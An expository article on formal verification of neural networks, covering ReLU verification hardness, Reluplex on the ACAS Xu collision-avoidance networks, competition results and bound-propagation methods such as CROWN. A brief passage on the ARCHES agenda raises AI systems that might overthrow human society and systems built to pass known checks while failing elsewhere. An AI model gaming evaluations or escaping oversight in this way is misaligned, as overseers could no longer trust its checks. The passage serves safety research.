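# Formal verification of learned components: proofs about single neural networks and about systems in which they interact

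## What it means to prove something about a learned component

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that software or hardware meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Computer scientists have worked on it since the late 1960s, and makers of aircraft software now rely on it. The certification standard for airborne software has accepted formal proofs since a revision in the 2010s (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*).

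People wrote the software in those cases. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody wrote the rule it follows, so engineers cannot check the component by reading its rule line by line. According to Urban and Miné, the first formal method for neural networks handled a network with three hidden nodes. The field has since grown enough to hold a yearly competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next edition took place in Lisbon in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

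Most of this work examines one network in detail and leaves out whatever surrounds it. Researchers in a separate tradition verify whole designs in which many agents interact, and they simplify the agents to do so.

### A network as a function

Once training ends, the weights of a network (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay fixed. The network is then an ordinary mathematical function f, which turns one list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, into another. It does so in layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), whose *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* is a standard survey, layer i takes the vector zᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

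zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a vector of constants, and σ is an activation function, usually applied to each entry separately. Much of the verification literature assumes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A ReLU node is always in one of two modes, and it is linear in both. If an engineer knew the mode of every node, the network would reduce to a linear function, which is easy to reason about. But a network with n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes. In *Reluplex*, a paper on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

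Some networks are small enough to verify by hand. One example has a single input x and two ReLU nodes, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is the first minus the second. When x is zero or more, the nodes hold x and 0, so the output is x. When x is negative, they hold 0 and −x, so the output is again x. Checking these two cases proves that the output equals the input for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

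### Properties and counterexamples

A property, or specification, consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. The claim to prove is

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in terms of a precondition, here that x is in X, and a postcondition, that f(x) is in Y. A verifier is a program that tries to settle the claim, in practice by looking for an x in X for which f(x) falls outside Y. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains, showing that no such x exists proves the property, while finding one gives a counterexample. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once.

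The search can also be written as an optimisation problem. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) measure how far an output violates the requirement and look for the largest violation over X. They do not need its exact value, because an upper bound below zero proves that the requirement holds throughout X.

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Interest in it grew after Szegedy and colleagues discovered that imperceptible changes to an image can alter the label that an accurate classifier gives it. Take an image x₀ to which the network assigns the label c. The network is locally robust at x₀, within a distance ε, if

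for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, f(x)_c > f(x)_j for every other label j.

The distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel, because X then has flat sides, which suit linear methods. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a proof for a negligible ε shows little about real robustness, while a large ε allows pictures so different that another label would be reasonable.

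The formula covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so proving it for a thousand images does not prove it for the next. Nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. The formula, as written here, also does not require c to be correct, so a network can be provably robust even when it classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

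### Soundness, completeness and testing

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Soundness is essential because a proof from an unsound tool can't be trusted, but many verifiers give up completeness for speed.

Suppose we change the hand-checked network so that its output is the sum of the two nodes, which is the absolute value of x, and let x range from −1 to 1. The true outputs lie between 0 and 1. A fast method might bound each node separately, find that each lies between 0 and 1, and conclude that the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two nodes are never both positive. The method has used a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones. It therefore returns "unknown" when used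 to check whether the output can exceed 1. Splitting the inputs into negative and non-negative ones proves that it cannot, since one node is zero in each half. This technique, called branch and bound, splits the problem into cases and bounds each until the verifier has proved them all or found a counterexample. Complete verifiers for large networks work in much the same way, and they are slow because there are so many cases.

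Testing takes less work than proof, and a single failure disproves a property, but a passed test covers only one input. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 grey-scale image can move by at most one shade up or down, the image has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10³⁷⁴. The usual argument for testing is statistical, since good accuracy on held-out examples predicts good accuracy on new examples from the same source. Dvijotham and colleagues observe that this is not enough where safety is critical. An adversary can also choose inputs from a different source. Deliberate attacks on the network make a harder test, but an attack may fail only because it is weak.

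A proof about a network may not hold once the network is deployed. Most verifiers reason about a mathematical network that computes with real numbers, and "sound" normally refers to that network. The deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so its output can depend on the precision and order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that behave properly in theory but badly on particular hardware or software, and they misled every verifier they tested. They designed these networks to be malicious, so the result does not mean that ordinary proofs usually fail in deployment.

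### Three objects of proof

The phrase "verified machine learning" can refer to a trained network, to the software that trains it, or to a system that contains it.

Urban and Miné found that most verification research concerns trained networks. A proof about a trained network takes the weights as given and does not depend on how they were produced.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, proved that their training program, Certigrad, computes what its mathematical description requires. Such a proof is useful because, when training goes badly, a programming error looks much like noisy data or a poor choice of model and can go unnoticed for years. The proof covers only the training code, which can be correct and still produce a network that misclassifies stop signs.

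For a system that contains a network, Cordeiro and colleagues break the proof into three steps:

1. The network f has some property of its own, stated over lists of numbers.
2. Any network with that property, once joined to the code that translates real quantities into numbers and back, has a property stated in terms of the actual problem.
3. Any component with this second property makes the whole program meet its requirement.

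Only the first step involves the weights. The second is awkward because a meaningful quantity and its numerical code do not match exactly. If a program stores "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1, a verifier will commonly consider every number in between, including meaningless values such as 0.97. Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. Doing all three steps in a single general-purpose proof tool would avoid some of the trouble, but such tools work poorly on networks. According to *Vehicle* (2024), which presents a language for joining the steps, the largest network that anyone had verified purely in an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred nodes.

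System proofs also rest on assumptions about the world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) describes their general form as a theorem that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Even when the theorem is true, the system can be harmful because the assumptions may fail or the requirements may be wrong. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt and cleans it up again.

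### Depth and breadth

Such proofs can be compared by depth and breadth. Depth is how exactly a proof treats the component's actual weights and all the inputs in the set. Breadth is how much interaction the proof covers, in time steps, surroundings and number of agents. Neither is a measured quantity, since depth has no unit and there is no general way to decide whether a hundred time steps with one car is broader than one time step with five cars.

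Suppose a neural network controls a car's brakes. It takes in the car's speed and the distance to an obstacle ahead, and outputs how hard to brake.

*Open-loop verification* concerns a single run of the network from input to output. For example, a verifier can prove, for the exact weights, that the network brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more for every gap up to 30 metres and every speed up to 25 metres per second. But a car that reaches the 30-metre mark at 20 metres per second and brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second, even though the network satisfied the property at every moment.

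*Closed-loop verification* covers the network acting repeatedly on surroundings that feed its next input. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) set this out in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. If s is the state of the surroundings and t is the rule by which they change, then

next s = t(s, f(s)).

The claim might now be that a car starting 60 to 80 metres away, at no more than 15 metres per second, does not touch the obstacle within 200 steps of 0.1 seconds each. This is closer to what a passenger cares about, but proving it also requires a model of the brakes and the road, and knowledge of what the network does beyond 30 metres, where it might let the car speed up.

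*A multi-agent claim* covers several agents whose actions affect one another. If a second car with its own network follows the first, a proof about stationary obstacles doesn't apply to it, because the car ahead moves. The next state, t(s, f₁(s), f₂(s)), depends on both networks, and the claim is that the cars never collide, whichever permitted position they start from.

With twenty cars, an analyst may replace the networks with an assumed rule, for instance that a car within 30 metres of an obstacle brakes at between 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The proof then covers any controller that obeys the rule, but it applies to the actual cars only once someone shows that their networks obey it, which is an open-loop question about the networks' weights. Research on multi-agent systems had long worked with hand-written programs and models, and Akintunde and colleagues wrote in 2018 that none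 of the field's methods could give guarantees about systems produced by machine learning.

The field's common tools are still geared mostly towards single networks. For example, when Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed VNN-LIB in 2025, the format in which competition entrants receive the properties to check could refer to only one network at a time.

### The case for proof in the ARCHES agenda

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions for their potential to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The third is formal verification of machine learning. They want it used alongside experiments, mainly because some experiments are too dangerous to run, such as the test "will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?"

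Some argue that engineers who build a bridge or launch a rocket test the parts and also reason from established physics to limits on what the whole can bear. Writing out this reasoning shows which assumptions, if false, would make the bridge collapse.

The analogy is fair about method, but it makes the field seem more advanced than it is. Bridge engineers have settled physics and an agreed idea of collapse, whereas nobody has written "overthrows human society" as a set Y of forbidden outputs. Critch and Krueger accept that formal criteria on that scale would depend on other research, including models of human thinking and of coordination. They also warn against publishing every specification, because developers could then build systems that pass the known checks and fail elsewhere. When the stakes are very high, they would always withhold some criteria until the final deployment decision.

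As evidence that work could begin at once, they cite five examples:

- Dvijotham and colleagues bound how badly a trained network can violate a requirement, such as robustness to small changes in an image.
- Katz and colleagues prove or refute statements about the outputs of ReLU networks.
- Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, check whether a network can ever produce a given output, with a controller that balances a pole on a cart as their case.
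- Akintunde and colleagues check whether a network and its environment, acting on each other over time, can reach an unwanted state.
- Selsam and colleagues verify the code that trains a model.

Only Akintunde and colleagues verify a closed-loop system, in which a network's outputs affect its later inputs, and their system has a single agent. None of the five papers verifies two learned components that act on each other. The agenda covers formal verification in its chapter on one human who delegates to one AI system.

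## Collision-avoidance networks: checking single decisions with Reluplex

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns the crew of nearby traffic and helps them avoid it. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and its variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises only on left or right turns. Katz and colleagues used a prototype of ACAS Xu as the main test of Reluplex, their verifier for ReLU networks.

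The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advisory for each set of sensor readings in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 GB, a worrying amount for the certified computers on board an aircraft, so other engineers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Their prototype had 45 small networks, which together needed less than 3 MB, and early results suggested no loss of safety.

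Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

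Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters. They are tiny by the standards of machine learning, but dedicated verifiers before Reluplex could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that this was not enough for the networks, because an untested input between two tested ones can still produce a wrong advisory.

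### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues based their hardness proof on 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known method is fast on all such formulas. If every formula can be turned into a small network and a property, then a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

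The translation uses 1 for true and 0 for false, and each variable becomes an input of the network. "Not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result for a clause is 0 if all three of its terms are 0. It is 1 if at least one term is 1, because the ReLU stops the result from rising further when two or three terms are 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether the sum can equal n.

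One difficulty remains, which is that a network's inputs can be any real numbers and nothing has yet ruled out 0.5. If every variable is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, so every formula would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by requiring that

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

lie between 0 and a small number ε. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the requirement holds, and in fact it holds for every x from 0 to 1. A construction that does work is x − max(0, 2x − 1), which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. Requiring it to be 0 forces x to be 0 or 1.

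The theorem is correct even though the original proof was not. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired this step and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer. An NP-completeness proof must also show that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and the original proof had a gap there too. Katz and colleagues proposed checking a counterexample by running the network on it, but the real numbers in it can take unlimited space to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), a later version of the same work, supplied the missing limit on the counterexample's length.

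The 2026 verification competition used the translation to test verifiers. One set of problems consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, written as ReLU networks. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know which, so they can catch wrong answers. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools got all 100 right. This is compatible with NP-completeness, which concerns the worst case, because many individual problems are easy.

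Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to verify ReLU networks without checking most of the possible combinations of node modes. Each node is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero), so a network with n nodes has 2ⁿ combinations, each of which gives a linear problem. For 300 nodes, checking every combination would mean solving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear problems.

### How Reluplex works

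The name Reluplex combines "ReLU" and "simplex". The simplex method is a standard algorithm for linear constraints, written as equations between variables that have lower and upper bounds. It gives each variable a trial value. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may be out of bounds, and the method repairs those one at a time.

The equations express some of the variables, called basic variables, in terms of the others. The method has two main operations. An *update* changes a nonbasic variable and adjusts the basic ones to match. To change a basic variable directly, the method first performs a *pivot*, which rewrites the equations so that this variable swaps roles with a nonbasic one. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move it back toward its bounds without violating its own, the constraints have no solution.

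Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly, since max(0, x) is not linear. Reluplex therefore represents each node by a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output. Linear equations connect the nodes of one layer to those of the next. The two variables in a pair may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, just as an ordinary variable may temporarily be out of bounds.

To check a property, the user asks Reluplex for an input that violates it. The search then runs as follows:

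1. Reluplex brings all variables within their bounds, using the simplex operations.
2. It looks for a pair in which the outgoing value differs from max(0, incoming value), and changes one of the two to make them agree. This may need a pivot first. If the repair pushes another variable out of bounds, the search returns to step 1.
3. If the same pair has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. The node is active in one and inactive in the other.
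4. The search ends with a counterexample if all bounds and all pairs are satisfied. It ends with a proof if every case has turned out to be impossible.

The number five came from experiments. Each split can double the remaining work, and most nodes never need one.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds as it goes. Suppose the equations imply that the value entering a node is at least 0.2. The node must then be active, so Reluplex can skip the inactive case. A split on one node often tightens the bounds on many others. In Katz and colleagues' ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the nodes often fixed the modes of all the rest.

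Sometimes tightening produces a contradiction, such as a lower bound above an upper bound, which means the current case is impossible. An early split may be the cause. If there are eight splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, Reluplex can undo the last three at once without exploring their alternatives. Katz and colleagues borrowed this technique from solvers for logical formulas.

The Reluplex procedure is provably sound and complete, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. Rounding errors could therefore, in principle, lead to a wrong answer.

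### A worked example with two nodes

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one input x, two ReLU nodes and one output y. Let p and q be the values that enter the nodes, and p⁺ and q⁺ the values that leave them. The equations are

p = x, q = −x, y = p⁺ + q⁺.

Reluplex checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. An extra variable for each equation measures how far the two sides differ, and it has to end at 0. The search then takes five steps.

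| Step | x | p | p⁺ | q | q⁺ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from p⁺ + q⁺ |
| Raise p⁺ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p⁺ differs from max(0, p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q differs from −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

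The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and Reluplex found it without a single split.

Katz and colleagues mistakenly state that this network's output always equals its input. The equations give y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x, so an input of −0.5 gives an output of 0.5. The two functions agree for inputs from 0 to 1, so the example still works. If the inputs ranged from −1 to 0 instead, someone who trusted the description would expect no solution, but Reluplex would correctly find one. A verifier checks the equations it receives, which may differ from what their author has in mind.

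### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on two of the networks. They posed eight simple questions about whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and gave each solver four hours per question. The correct answer to all eight was yes.

Reluplex answered all eight questions, seven of them in under ten seconds and the other in 93. Four solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic (SMT solvers) did much worse. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it had to split cases on those five but not on the three it answered. Every question had a positive answer, so this comparison tested how well the programs find inputs but not whether they can prove that none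 exist.

The main experiment did test this, using ten properties, φ1 to φ10, which describe sensible advice in particular situations. The times below are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | held on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
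| φ2: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| φ3: if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | held on all | 7.8 hours (28,156 seconds) |
| φ4: if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | held on all | 3.5 hours |
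| φ5: if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | held | 5.4 hours |
| φ6: if the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 50 hours |
| φ7: if vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| φ8: if vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
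| φ9: if the last advice was "weak right" but an intruder is near, the advice is "strong left" | 1 | held | 28 hours |
| φ10: if the intruder is far away and the last advice was "strong left", the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 5.5 hours |

Out of 171 combinations of a network and a property, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and left 5 open. It avoided nearly all the cases that would come from splitting on every node. Each network has 300 nodes, but for φ3 the deepest chain of splits in a network averaged 22, and Reluplex made 52,080 splits in total across all 42 networks.

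φ7 is hard to check partly because it covers the networks' whole range of distances, angles and speeds, whereas most of the other properties cover only a small part of that range.

For φ8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same kind of disagreement, and the team planned to retrain the network. For φ2, people examined the 35 failures and judged the behaviour acceptable, so the property was at fault. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample proves only that the network and the specification disagree, and an engineer still has to judge which is wrong.

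Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs and with five distances δ. Running time rose steeply with δ. At one input, a proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. At another, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025, but for δ = 0.05 it found an input that changed the advisory.

A stronger property, global robustness, requires that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input range, give similar outputs. To check it, Katz and colleagues used two copies of the network and gave them slightly different inputs. This doubles the number of ReLU nodes and means the check must cover the whole input range, and they succeeded only with small networks.

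### What φ3 does and does not guarantee

φ3 is one of the clearest successes in the table, and it sounds like a safety guarantee. Its exact conditions are narrow. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flies in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft itself flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

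For every combination of values in these ranges, the proof guarantees that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network advises a turn.

The property does not specify the direction of the turn. A network would satisfy φ3 even if it always advised turning towards the intruder or switched between advising left and right turns every second.

The turn would also come very late. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and cover the last 1,800 feet between them in less than a second. In that time, an immediate strong turn would move the turning aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. Whether they collide therefore depends mostly on their difference in altitude and on the advice the system gave earlier, at distances that φ3 does not cover.

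The conditions cover about one forty-millionth of φ7's input range. Head-on encounters are more important than most, so this share doesn't measure how much the conditions matter. But describing good advice everywhere would take a great many properties this narrow.

φ3 also leaves out three of the 45 networks, those for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" is a reasonable answer there, because the intruder is at a different altitude and will stay there for at least a minute.

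Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a network, and none is about collisions. Katz and colleagues listed as future work a proof that an aircraft following the advisories avoids collisions. Researchers later simulated whole encounters and found some in which aircraft guided by these networks collided.

### Marabou and current verifiers

In 2019, Katz and a larger group of colleagues presented Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and extended the first four properties to all 45 networks. Marabou can also translate a verification problem into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that is either 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU node is active. A general optimisation solver such as Gurobi can then do the search.

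Researchers still use Marabou in this way. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) modified it to export such programs to an open-source solver that can reuse work from an earlier problem, including the tree of cases it has already explored. This suits experiments like that of Katz and colleagues, who checked the same input repeatedly with slightly different values of δ. Reuse shortened the running time in most of Bosman and colleagues' experiments and let the solver finish some problems that it could not finish from scratch within the time limit. They chose the solver because it makes the effect easy to study, and they do not present it as a match for the best verifiers.

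The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark. The yearly verification competition tests the original properties φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 problems in total. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per problem, and the 2026 competition kept this limit. The original running times had ranged from seconds to days.

Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186 problems within the limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The problems include φ7 and the four cases of φ1 that Reluplex had left open. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 problems in the published list in less than three seconds. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. Some of the progress comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines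 with graphics processors, but most of the leading tools also use better bounding and splitting methods than those of 2017.

The benchmark is still not trivial. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits cases, settled 92 of the 186. The organisers also penalised three other tools for a total of 50 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An early version of one of them, Agate, produced 46 of these answers because of a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

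Researchers have begun to make harder verification problems from existing ones. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network as another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It replaces nodes whose mode never changes over the given inputs with nodes whose mode does. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how a network represents its function, as well as on the function itself. The 2026 competition included 120 problems from this project, some of which started from ACAS Xu networks.

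The competition has also returned to comparisons between two runs. A 2026 version of the VNN-LIB format allows a property to refer to several networks or several runs of the same one. It can therefore express monotonicity, for example, which means that a larger input always gives a larger output. The organisers included 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. The organisers had not yet published a description of these problems, so it is unclear whether the violations would matter in flight.

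### What aviation certification asks for

ACAS Xu was a research prototype when Katz and colleagues studied it. Collins Aerospace, a large supplier of aircraft equipment, contributed the networks for a benchmark to the competition to show its researchers a realistic case from aviation. This benchmark gives a better idea of what a company might want to prove to a certification authority.

These networks estimate remaining useful life, which is how long a part such as a bearing, pump or engine will last before it needs repair or replacement. An airline could use the estimate to service parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could see it during flight. The three networks have 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings from several successive moments, and up to 262,000 parameters.

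The company checks them for three kinds of property:

- *Robustness* means that the estimate stays close to its original value when some of the readings change. The properties let between 2 and 16 inputs vary, by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity* means that the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift steadily one way. A part that shows more wear should not get a longer predicted life, for instance.
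- *If-then properties* require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

In the description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, Collins Aerospace explains why it wants such proofs. Aircraft makers need certification authorities to approve products that use machine learning, and they must use rigorous design and verification methods for safety-critical functions. An important part of this is showing "the absence of unintended functionalities", or behaviour that nobody asked for. The company cites here *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report it published with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in April 2023.

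A claim that a system has no unwanted behaviour covers all inputs, so it calls for proof rather than tests. However, the statement comes from a company that hopes to have its products approved. It shows that the company and a regulator take formal proofs seriously as evidence, but it does not make such proofs a requirement.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues found that seven tools settled all 62 of these problems, proving 45 properties and finding violations of the other 17. More tools succeeded here than on ACAS Xu, even though the networks are much larger. This is probably because many of the properties let only a few inputs vary around a fixed point, while some ACAS Xu properties span large parts of the input space. The violations do not show that the networks are unsafe, because a 40% change in several readings may never occur in practice.

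The robustness and monotonicity properties are local and cover only inputs near points that the company picks at random from its test data. An applicant who relied on them would also have to argue that the data resemble future flights. But the network estimates a part's remaining life and does not steer the aircraft, so its output has little effect on the readings it receives next. An open-loop proof therefore leaves out less here than for ACAS Xu, where each turn changes the position and heading from which the system computes its next advice.

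## Image classifiers: proving robustness by bounding every layer

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a verifier can cut the range of each input into pieces and check the pieces separately. This does not work for images, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Image classifiers are also larger, often with millions of parameters. The leading verifiers for them therefore compute bounds on every node's output, layer by layer, and split cases only when those bounds are too loose to decide whether the classifier is robust.

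The property to be proved is usually local robustness. The verifier checks each alternative label separately, so with 100 labels it needs 99 proofs for one image.

A small example can show how the methods differ. Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1, which might stand for a change in brightness. The score of a rival label is

s(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5).

The correct label has a fixed score slightly above 0.6, so the decision cannot change if s ≤ 0.6 for every x in the range. This bound holds because s is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A person can check this on a graph when the function has one input, but not when it has 3,072.

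### Intervals

The simplest method finds a lowest and a highest possible value for each number in the network. Suppose the values entering a layer lie between l and u. A weighted sum is highest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits:

highest = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Swapping u and l gives the lowest value. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero, and the calculation repeats for the next layer. All of this takes only about as much computation as running the network a few times.

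In the example, node 1 receives x, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Node 2 receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The score is highest if node 1 outputs 1 and node 2 outputs 0, which gives s ≤ 1. This bound is correct but does not prove that s ≤ 0.6.

The two outputs cannot occur together, because node 1 outputs 1 only at x = 1, where node 2 outputs 0.5. Intervals don't capture that both nodes depend on the same x. In a deep network the error tends to grow, because each layer starts from the previous layer's loose bounds.

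### A line above and a line below each node

Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. Two well-known methods that use them are CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), and DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019).

Let a be the value that enters a node, with a between l and u. If a cannot change sign, the node has only one possible mode and is exactly linear. Otherwise the node is undecided, and its output lies between two straight lines:

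αa ≤ max(0, a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1.

The verifier works backwards from the score to be bounded. To get an upper bound, it replaces each node that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each node that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the pixels are left. The result is a linear function of the image, which is maximized by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range gives the larger total. The ranges l and u come from the same calculation, applied to each earlier layer in turn.

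In the example, the upper line for node 1 is 0.5x + 0.5. Node 2 has a negative coefficient, so it needs its lower line, α(x − 0.5). Together they give

s ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 2α(x − 0.5).

CROWN and DeepPoly set the slope of the lower line to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The range of node 2 is mostly negative, so the slope is 0. The bound becomes 0.5x + 0.5, which reaches 1 at x = 1, no better than the bound from intervals.

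### Choosing better slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best slope. α-CROWN does this with the kind of gradient method used to train networks. The table shows the effect of the slope in the example.

| Lower slope α of node 2 | Upper bound on s(x) | Highest value for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5x | 1.5 |
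| 1 | 1.5 − 1.5x | 3 |

The best slope is 0.25, where the terms in x cancel. The bound of 0.75 is tighter than before but still above 0.6.

A real network has a slope for every undecided node, and the slopes affect one another. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN jointly optimises the bounds on the inner layers and the output. The search can stop before reaching the optimum, because the resulting bound is looser but still valid.

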